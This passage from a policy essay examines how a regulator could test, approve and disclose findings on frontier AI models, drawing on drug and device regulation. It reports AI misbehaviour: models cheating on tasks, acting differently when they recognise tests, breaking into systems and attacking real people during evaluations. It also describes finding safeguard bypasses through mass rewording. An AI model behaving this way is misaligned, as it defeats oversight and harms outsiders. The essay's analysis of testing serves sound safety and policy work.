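If 65% of people want required review and 69% do not say they trust the government to regulate AI responsibly, at least 34% must be in both groups. This is a rough estimate because one poll covered likely voters and the other covered adults more generally, but no plausible correction would eliminate the overlap.

The two opinions are consistent. People answering a question about required review are comparing government checks with relying on the companies, and a person who distrusts both may still prefer two doubtful checks to one. Suppose a sceptical voter thinks that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, that companies would hold back three of them without any law, and that government testers would catch two more. Without review, 7 of the 97 released models would be dangerous, or about 7%. With review, 5 of 95 would be, or about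 5%. The voter has good reason both to support the law and not to treat an approved model as safe, since one in 19 would still be dangerous.

Voters may also want a regulator to have the power to stop a release because the threat affects how companies behave, much as people in Slovic's survey valued a local board that could close a nuclear plant. These voters may still doubt that officials would use the power well in a particular case, so they see the regulator as legitimate without trusting its findings.

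People can even want a formal rule because they distrust officials, since a statute would limit what officials could do. The preference for a bipartisan agency makes sense for the same reason, since neither party could control the verdicts.

So large majority support for mandatory review does not mean that a large majority would believe its results. The experiment on seals is a better guide, because it found that a seal raised trust only among people who trusted the issuer. If approval of a frontier model worked the same way, and Americans saw the approving body as just another part of the government, approval would reassure fewer than a third of them at first. That estimate would be too low if people saw the body as separate from the government, as they apparently see the Mayo Clinic, and too high if the first approvals became a partisan dispute.

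## Can an AI model be tested well enough for approval to mean something?

In the experiments with certification labels, people trusted labelled AI systems more even when the label covered little that mattered to them. Approval would deserve that extra trust only if the tests behind it could distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Drug trials can often make approval meaningful because researchers decide in advance what they will give, to whom, and what they will count. In a trial of a cholesterol drug, patients with high cholesterol take a fixed dose and the researchers count heart attacks, the trial's endpoint. A frontier model has no single dose, disease or endpoint. People use it to write software, plan holidays and ask about symptoms, and the worst harms that governments fear have not happened yet. Carpenter and Ezell thought this mismatch was perhaps the greatest obstacle to an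 FDA for AI.

### What counts as the product

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients. But developers update AI models, and other companies fine-tune them (train them further on their own examples) or build them into software that lets them run programs and search private files. Any of these changes can make a model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide which ones create a new product and whether a report of harm from one version is evidence about the others.

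In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone who knew the institute had examined Mythos 5 could not tell from the new version number whether its findings still applied to 5.1.

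Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might need to approve some later modifications of a model as well as the original. They also consider approval for companies that build products on someone else's model, but those companies often lack the staff and inside knowledge to test it thoroughly.

Medical device rules offer a way to handle updates. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new review each time. An AI regulator could accept similar plans and require a fresh review whenever a change raised a model's score on a fixed set of danger tests above a stated level. This would still take a lot of testing, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that fast releases and high computing costs were already making it hard for testers to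 keep up. No plan could cover the changes that other people make to an open-weight model after downloading it.

### Harms without known odds

Drug reviewers have blood tests that detect liver damage from medicines, and decades of records on how often that damage leads to a transplant or death. Nobody has comparable records for AI models that help someone build a biological weapon.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known odds, like those at a roulette table, from cases where people can list the possible outcomes but not their odds. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be even harder to assess, because the list is probably incomplete. Testers rely heavily on red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave, and they mostly try things somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests American regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis,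 which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Carpenter and Ezell recommend giving red-teamers deeper access to models, studying what happens inside a model as well as what it produces, testing in realistic settings, and collecting reports of incidents. They also recommend starting with lighter rules, as American drug regulation did. The 1906 drug law let officials inspect drugs and remove them from sale but not block them beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against refusing every model for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. They acknowledge that starting with lighter rules and learning gradually works only if small harms come before very large ones.

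### Harm to people who never used the model

A drug trial can count most of a drug's harms because those harms happen to the people who take it. A trial of an AI model's users could miss the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, who may never have used the model. Failing a review also might not keep a model out of use, because thieves could steal and run it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused.

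Because the danger crosses borders, Carpenter and Ezell think that similar rules in different countries would matter much more for AI than for medicines. They note that training the largest models takes huge amounts of computing power, which might help officials find undeclared projects. They also take some encouragement from European drug regulators, who once accepted weaker evidence than the FDA and later moved towards the American standard. But if every country had the same rules, regulators could learn less by comparing them.

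These remedies make a rule easier to enforce, but testers still have to measure the danger to outsiders. As in a drug trial, researchers can randomly give some novices an AI model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The result shows how much the model helps, but the trial can't measure how many people want to do harm, which also determines how much harm follows.

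Testing can also put outsiders at risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. That month, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task the AI Security Institute had set it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a regulator overcomes all of these problems. It has one fixed model and a clear definition of failure, and its testers run thousands of tests without seeing a single failure. They can then work out how high the true failure rate might still be:

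1. Call the failure rate p. The chance that the model passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the rate at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

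If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a model would pass all of n independent tests less than 5% of the time. When a model does pass all n, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
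| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But ChatGPT was already receiving more than a billion requests a day in 2025. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion, testers would need three billion tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to drugs. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none develops a particular side effect, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept that risk partly because 100,000 later patients would suffer about 100 cases at most, and doctors could notice them and warn others. For AI, how much the remaining risk matters depends on the kind of failure. A model that got 300,000 train times wrong in a billion answers would be very reliable, but a single workable recipe for a new pathogen might be too many.

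The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If testers write 100 scenarios and word each one 100 ways, they have 10,000 tests. But if the model treats all the wordings of a scenario alike, they have only 100 independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 3%. Tests can also leave out whole kinds of use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on one in 100 of those, it would fail 100,000 times in a billion uses. Even unlimited testing on the other 99% would not reveal these failures.

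Deliberate misuse is even harder to test for, because attackers don't send typical requests. If a model refuses a forbidden request 9,999 times out of 10,000 when someone rewords it at random, a program that tries 30,000 wordings has about a 95% chance of getting an answer. The attacker can then publish the wording that worked. In December 2025 the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system the AI Security Institute had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Between generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours.

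The time and effort needed to break a model are a better measure here than its failure rate. Safe manufacturers similarly rate a safe by how many minutes it resists a burglar with tools. Difficult tests can also make the 3/n limit too pessimistic for ordinary users, since a model that withstands 10,000 skilled attacks will probably fail less often when it isn't under attack, though nobody knows how much less.

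### Models that recognise tests

Even a large and varied set of tests is informative only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell mentioned the worry that training might teach advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Since then, models have become more likely to recognise tests. According to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, models often write that they are being tested, guess why, and occasionally change their behaviour as a result.

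In something close to a worst case, a model would recognise 90% of 10,000 tests and behave well in all of those, whatever it would do in real use. Only the other 1,000 tests would then count as evidence. If the model passed all 1,000, it could still fail once in 333 uses, or 3 million times in a billion.

The real effect could be much smaller, because a model can suspect a test without acting differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The usual fear is that models behave better when tested, but all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and a false purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction from the true one. The gap between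 tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A regulator that relied on such tests might therefore refuse a model that would have behaved well.

Other evidence points towards the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, describes giving Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

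Anthropic's own tests leave it unclear whether a model makes better or worse choices when it suspects it is being tested. When the company examined the inner workings of Mythos 5.2 during its audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company had published almost nothing on whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

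When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good results are weakened as evidence more than its bad ones. Good behaviour in such a test may disappear in real use. If the model behaves badly, believing that its victims were simulated is a weak excuse, because it could make the same mistake outside a test. Mythos 5 made that mistake in July, when it tried to tamper with software that real people relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

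Testers can respond by making tests more like real work and by comparing the results with how the model behaves outside them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks alongside simulated deployment, adversarial audits and monitoring of the company's own use of its models. Records of that internal use would be particularly useful to a regulator because they exist before the public release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that the research group agreed in November to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

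Testers often learn that a model suspects a test by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but clues like this may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the British institute expected.

### Claims that tests can support

No test could justify certifying a frontier model as safe, but tests can support narrower claims that name the danger, the version and the date. For example, a regulator might report that in March 2027 ten specialists spent 400 hours trying to make a particular version, with its safeguards switched on, break into five test networks, and failed each time. Readers would know what the specialists had tried and when to stop relying on the result, such as when the developer changed the model or someone found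 a better method of attack.

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval process based on how American regulators certify aircraft. The regulator would write a list of requirements for a particular model, the developer would plan an experiment to check each one, and an approved model would come with a card stating the conditions under which the developer could release it. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements, and that nobody has a reliable experiment for some of them.

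Some developers already divide their safety claims in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) splits its assessment of one danger, that a model acts against its developer's intentions when the stakes are high, into eight claims of varying confidence. It rates it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe hidden flaw affecting all of its behaviour, but only "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training methods produced one. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

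### Examining medical AI like a clinician

Medical regulators face a smaller version of the same problem. A generative AI tool that answers doctors' questions can receive endless different requests and may answer the same question in different ways. In August 2026 the FDA published ideas for dealing with this in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be years away.

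The FDA concedes that testing every possible input may be unreasonable, and suggests examining AI tools much as medical schools examine students. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes a first-stage exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different groups of patients. A tool that passed would then be tested on real cases, perhaps using old records or running alongside clinicians without affecting anyone's care. The FDA might compare its performance with that of a median clinician.

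Comparing a model with human clinicians makes the statistics much easier. If clinicians make a mistake in about 5% of cases, a trial on 3,000 cases can measure a similar error rate in a model to within one percentage point. This method works for common mistakes but does little for rare disasters. It also can't show how much hacking ability is acceptable in a frontier model, because there is no human benchmark for that.

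The FDA would evaluate the finished medical product, not the foundation model (the general-purpose model the manufacturer builds on). The foundation model's developer could choose to file information about it, which manufacturers could cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Manufacturers would need contracts or technical controls to find out when a supplier had changed the model.

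When an approval covers one product with one purpose, it is clear what the regulator has approved. But the danger of a frontier AI system may lie in the underlying foundation model, whatever products other companies build on it. A government worried about biological weapons would still have to test the model directly.

The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Adrienne Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. She also finds that the FDA's paper does not explain how manufacturers should decide what performance is acceptable when a model's answers vary, which they need to know before they can design a test.

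In November 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in a medical journal that regulators license clinical AI much as they license doctors and nurses. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they think current FDA review works best for narrow tools from a single manufacturer. Under their scheme, an AI system would pass an exam and then work under supervision in accredited hospitals, as a junior doctor does. Its licence would state which tasks it could perform, for which patients, and how independently, and each hospital would decide whether to allow those tasks. The system would take an updated exam every year, and a board could order changes, put it on probation or revoke its licence.

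A licence of this kind is a narrow claim tied to a date, and patients already understand roughly what a medical licence means, but the comparison with doctors can mislead. An early version of ChatGPT passed the American medical licensing exam in 2023, and few people took that to mean it was ready to practise. A human who passes has usually shown other abilities during years of training, whereas an AI system can do well in an exam and still make mistakes that no doctor would. A flaw in a licensed model would also affect every hospital that used it, while a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

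## What would an AI approval body have to publish?

A regulator that tested a frontier model honestly would end up with a narrow finding and a list of things it did not know. Officials might prefer to publish only the word "approved", because the list could frighten people away from a model the regulator had just cleared. Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does reduce trust, though often by less than officials fear.

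### What frankness costs

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance about an imaginary vaccine, for example that its side effects were "acceptable". Others read specific facts that were either favourable or unfavourable (for example, that it was less effective than a flu vaccine). Unfavourable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories.

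Some of the drop in willingness to be vaccinated was reasonable, because people who learn that a vaccine works less well than a flu jab have good reason to want it less. Hiding that fact would have earned only misplaced trust. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns also interpret these results as showing that stating drawbacks frankly put people off barely more than vague reassurance did.

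Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment exactly, but British researchers have tested a similar idea with COVID-19 vaccines and nuclear power. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared one-sided texts adapted from official sources with balanced versions, which added risks, ranges of uncertainty and corrections of common myths. In April 2021, 1,959 unvaccinated adults read one of two texts about the vaccines. The balanced text made no significant difference to average trust or to people's intentions to get vaccinated. In another trial, 1,034 adults read about plans for a new nuclear power plant. They rated the balanced information 4.92 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the one-sided information 4.70, but people who read the one-sided text were more supportive of the plant.

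The nuclear result is the closer parallel to frontier AI, because people who live near a power plant cannot opt out of it. A regulator that published a balanced account of a model might gain trust for itself but lose support for the model. However, the researchers could not tell whether the one-sided text had raised support for the plant or the balanced text had lowered it, because they had not recorded participants' views beforehand.

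In both trials, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who were initially neutral or hostile. In the vaccine trial, only the most enthusiastic 14% found the one-sided text slightly more trustworthy. Approval of medical AI, by contrast, mainly reassured people who already liked the product, so frank reporting may gain the trust of some people whom a certificate does not reassure. However, the gains from the balanced text were small, and the texts named no source. Readers might trust the same words less if they came from an agency they already distrusted.

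### Expressing doubt

Admitting uncertainty early can also limit the damage when an estimate proves wrong. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults figures for either the effectiveness or the safety of an imaginary vaccine. Some saw a single estimate and others also saw a range. Later in the survey, participants learned that the vaccine had performed as badly as the range allowed. For example, the rate of serious side effects was 6 in 10,000 rather than the estimated 2 in 10,000. People who had seen a range for effectiveness remained more willing to take the vaccine than those who had seen only the single figure. The effect for safety was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. The correction came within the same survey, and the sample was unusually keen on vaccines, so a regulator whose mistake emerged a year later might get less protection.

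Trust also depends on how uncertainty is expressed and where it comes from. In their review of earlier research, Stedtnitz and colleagues cite *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which found that expressing uncertainty in words reduced trust but giving a numerical range did not. People react worst to uncertainty that comes from disagreement among experts, which is awkward for a regulator that intends to publish dissenting opinions. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people who read that the evidence for a claim about eye protection and COVID-19 was of low quality trusted the claim less and were less inclined to wear eye protection, which is a sensible response if the quality rating is accurate.

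Exaggerated doubt is harmful. In 2025 the CDC replaced a clear statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one emphasising that nobody could rule out a link. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and had less trust in the health authority behind it. The researchers advised authorities to test new messages before releasing them, and an AI regulator could cheaply test drafts of its announcements.

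### Openness about decisions

*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, which pools 49 studies, found that transparency raised trust in government slightly on average, and that openness about how officials reach decisions helped less than other kinds.

Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, studied 1,546 Dutch adults and three real regulators. Some participants read only a general description of a regulator. Others also read that it had given an offender a second chance and then imposed a penalty, and some of these were told the reasons and the procedure as well. Learning about the decisions raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but not significantly in the financial regulator. The text people read accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Adding the reasons made a clear difference only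 for the education inspectorate, whose decision participants considered the hardest to make.

An AI regulator may be able to discuss dangerous details in private without losing legitimacy, provided that it gives proper reasons for its decisions. For *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) gave participants descriptions of school decisions. People were more willing to accept how officials had decided if the officials carefully explained their reasons afterwards, even when they had met behind closed doors. Opening the meeting helped further only if the debate was respectful and well reasoned. But de Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness works less well for decisions that trade off human life or well-being, as many AI approvals would.

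Partial disclosure can reduce trust. In an experiment with the minutes of a local council, reported in *Transparency of public decision-making*, people who saw only restricted information thought the council less honest than people who had not read the minutes. Those who saw more information thought it less competent, perhaps because real meetings fell short of what they had imagined. Merely having a right to information does not seem to reassure people either. In two experiments reported in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, reminding Americans of their rights under the Freedom of Information Act did not raise their trust in government agencies.

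### What drug regulators disclose

When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes the reviews by its own doctors and statisticians, with trade secrets removed. If it consults outside advisers, it usually releases the briefing papers beforehand, holds the meeting in public, and publishes how each adviser voted. Doctors and insurers therefore knew that no adviser had backed the evidence for Aduhelm.

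The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment of every medicine it approves or refuses. In October 2016 it also began to publish the companies' trial reports, with personal details and commercial secrets removed. These reports can run to thousands of pages. The agency suspended the scheme for most medicines in 2018, while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023.

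For a long time the FDA was much less open about refusals. It explains a refusal to the company in a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies in the application and may recommend further trials. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, sent between 2020 and 2024. However, all of them concerned products that the agency later approved, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*).

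In September 2025 the FDA released 89 more letters and promised to publish new ones promptly. It stopped in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned it for an unnamed drug company, asking it to give firms more say in the process and remove all confidential details. It resumed on 10 July, with 14 letters according to Fierce Biotech (2026) and 16 according to BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026). By then the agency had also proposed a rule to make the policy more secure. An AI regulator that published refusals only at its leaders' discretion could expect similar interruptions, so the law that created it should specify what it must disclose.

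### Who uses the documents

On its *Complete Response Letters* page, the FDA lists restoring public trust among its reasons for publishing the letters. Americans' confidence in the agency was nonetheless lower in August 2026 than two years earlier. Too much else had changed to tell what effect the letters had, and few members of the public are likely to have read one.

Investors and lawyers do read the FDA's refusal letters. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug companies, warns that shareholders may sue if a company's account of a refusal differs from the FDA's letter. In 2015, FDA staff led by Peter Lurie compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. For 11 of the refusals, the company issued no press release, and for 13 more, the press release matched nothing in the letter. Seven letters reported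 higher death rates among treated patients, but only one of the press releases mentioned this.

Researchers have used the same method to find errors in published science. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA reviews to trace 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or doubtful, journals had published three accurately and 11 as if the drug had worked, and had not published the other 22. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded.

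In both cases a few specialists found something that mattered to millions of patients. For AI, the likely readers would include security researchers, insurers, journalists and companies that buy access to models. A regulator could publish long technical reports for them, but ordinary people would need something shorter. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, quotes one expert who considers failures "first and foremost, sources of knowledge". The same applies to AI, since developers could use a rival's published refusal to avoid repeating its mistake.

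### Fact boxes

Schwartz and Woloshin, two Dartmouth physicians, designed a one-page "drug facts box" with a table showing how patients fared with and without a drug. In two randomised trials published in 2009, they gave Americans real drug advertisements and replaced the small print with fact boxes for half the participants. In the heartburn trial, 68% of people with the boxes chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those with the small print. In the other trial, 72% of people with the boxes correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without. Of the people without a box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

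Fact boxes can also make a product look better when the facts favour it. The Communication Initiative summarises research in which boxes showing a vaccine's benefits could make vaccination seem less risky and going unvaccinated seem more risky.

There are fewer facts about AI to put in the box. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 heart patients labels for two medical AI tools, with sections on accuracy, warnings, limitations and regulatory status. Evidence from everyday use was often missing, so the labels included a statement that nobody had evaluated the device in the real world. The patients wanted more detail, and they valued the regulatory status. Showing that status could discourage people from looking further, since a mention of approval seems to have left people in the smartwatch experiment feeling less need for other facts. A notice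 on a frontier model should therefore put the limits of the approval next to the verdict.

### Secrecy in American AI testing

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre had still not resumed publishing the reports by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasted it with the federal agency that publishes the results of its car crash tests.

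The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the White House's testing framework, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration had made an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Miami Herald's *White House order aims to promote artificial intelligence innovation and security* relays a report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose models the government tests, also pressed officials to disclose more about how they test.

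Some of the secrecy is justified. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, announced a platform that will grade models on data that nobody else has (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers had the questions in advance, they could train their models on the answers. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but not the subjects, the pass mark or the score.

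*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to a secret verdict on an AI model.

### What a regulator could publish safely

Most evidence about a model would be of little use to an attacker, and much of the rest is dangerous only temporarily. A regulator could sort the evidence as follows.

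| Evidence | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, dates, testers' qualifications and hours spent | With the decision | Outsiders can judge the effort, and attackers gain almost nothing |
| Subjects tested, pass marks and overall scores | With the decision, usually | Readers can tell a narrow pass from an easy one |
| Dissenting opinions | With the decision, without dangerous details | Doctors and insurers used such dissent over Aduhelm |
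| Test questions | When testers stop using them | Developers could train models on them |
| Ways round a model's safeguards | After the developer has fixed them | Anyone could copy a working method |
| Software flaws that a model finds during tests | After the software's owner has fixed them | Criminals could exploit them |
| Steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | Never | The danger does not expire |
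| Trade secrets | Only if the developer agrees | Rivals could copy them |

The hardest decision is whether to publish scores. Criminals could use a high hacking score to choose a model, though they could find out for themselves once the model was on sale. If the regulator refused to approve a model, thieves and foreign governments could use a detailed score to judge whether it was worth stealing. The regulator might then name the subject the model had failed but keep the margin secret.

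An approval body can publish useful results without helping attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, reported how long its testers took to get round models' safeguards but did not publish their methods.

### Vouching for the secret part

People who see a censored document may suspect dishonesty, so the regulator would need someone else to confirm that it hid only what was necessary. Britain tried something similar in 2016, when Parliament was debating whether intelligence agencies should have four powers to collect data in bulk. The government asked David Anderson, a barrister and then its independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to examine the case for these powers. He and three colleagues with security clearance read about 60 secret case studies. He published a long report, which found that the agencies had proved their need for three of them but not yet for the fourth. The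 campaign group Liberty still dismissed the review as rushed.

For an AI model, the reviewers could work in this way:

1. The regulator gives them the complete test file and does not choose which parts they see.
2. They pick some of the tests at random and repeat them. If 10% of the recorded results were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one of these about 96% of the time. If 5% were wrong, it would do so about 79% of the time.
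3. They compare the public notice with the file and ask whether anything missing would change a reader's view of the model.
4. They check the reason for each omission and set a date for reconsidering it.
5. They publish a signed statement under their own names, including any disagreement among themselves.

Reviewers can repeat a test only if they have access to the same version of the model, so the developer would have to preserve that version. The public would also have to trust the reviewers, as O'Neill's account of safeguards implies. But a regulator that wanted to mislead people would then need several outside reviewers to stay silent after risking their reputations on the statement.

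### A sample decision notice

The notice below uses an invented model, Heron 3.1, and invented figures. It gives ranges in numbers and puts the limits of the decision directly after the decision. The dissent concerns a real weakness in the figures. Two successes in 40 attempts is a rate of 5%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, well above the pass mark.

| Decision notice | Heron 3.1, with its safeguards switched on |
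|---|---|
| Decision, 1 March 2027 | The developer may offer Heron 3.1 to the public as an online service. It may not release the model for download. |
| What the decision means | Heron 3.1 passed tests for two dangers: helping people to attack computer networks and helping them to make biological weapons. The regulator does not certify that its answers are correct or that it is harmless. |
| Who tested it | Fourteen government specialists and six university researchers, over 25 working days. The developer paid a fixed fee and did not choose the testers. |
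| Computer attacks | Heron broke into 2 of 40 practice networks without human help. The pass mark was 4 or fewer (10%). The true rate is probably between 1% and 17%. |
| Biological weapons | Beginners attempted a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Nine of 60 succeeded with Heron, and 7 of 60 with only a search engine. The difference could be due to chance. Heron's true effect could be anything from 9 fewer successes per 100 people to 15 more. |
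| Safeguards | Skilled testers needed 31 hours to find a way round them. The developer has fixed that weakness, but others probably exist. |
| What nobody tested | Medical, legal and financial advice; effects on children and on jobs; versions that other companies have modified. Heron may also have recognised some tests and behaved differently because of it. |
| What the regulator is withholding | Test questions, until testers replace them; the way round the safeguards, until 1 June 2027; 11 pages on biology, indefinitely. Three outside reviewers with security clearance read the full file. They agree that this notice is a fair summary, and their signed statement is attached. |
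| Who disagreed | The panel voted 5 to 2 for approval. The two members who voted against wrote that 40 networks were too few to show that Heron's true success rate was below 10%. |
| Expiry | 31 August 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or anyone finds a quick way round its safeguards. |

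## Who would have to hold the power to refuse?

Anyone reading a notice like Heron's would want to know who appointed the panel, who paid it and whether a politician could have changed the result. The main candidates for holding the power to refuse approval are a government ministry, a bipartisan commission, state-licensed private evaluators, auditors hired by developers, and an international body. Governments have tried similar arrangements in other fields.

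| Decider | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Strength elsewhere | Fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The president or a minister | Taxpayers, often with fees from firms | The minister, the president or a court | The FDA has experienced reviewers who can refuse | A health secretary overrode the FDA in 2011 |
| Bipartisan commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | Taxpayers and licence fees | Congress or a court | No party may hold more than three of the five seats on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission let a damaged reactor keep running in 2001 |
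| Licensed evaluators | The developer, from a state-approved list | The developer | The licensing agency | Europe checks medical devices without a large state agency | A certifier missed fraudulent breast implants |
| Company-hired auditors | The developer | The developer | The developer can ignore them | Indian factories could find auditors easily | Many auditors wrongly reported that factories met pollution limits |
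| International body | Member governments | Member governments | Member governments | Nuclear inspectors work in many countries | They cannot close a plant, and they missed Iraq's secret programme |

### Ministers and commissioners

Most American bills give the power to a cabinet secretary, though they disagree about which one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would choose an under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules and license private evaluators. Only the Secretary could order a model off the market. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would place mandatory testing under the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A third bill would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to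 *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

A ministry can start work quickly, and voters know whom to blame for its decisions. But a minister can override the experts. In December 2011 the FDA's commissioner was ready to let girls under 17 buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, overruled her. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA before. In 2013 a federal judge called the decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the age limit.

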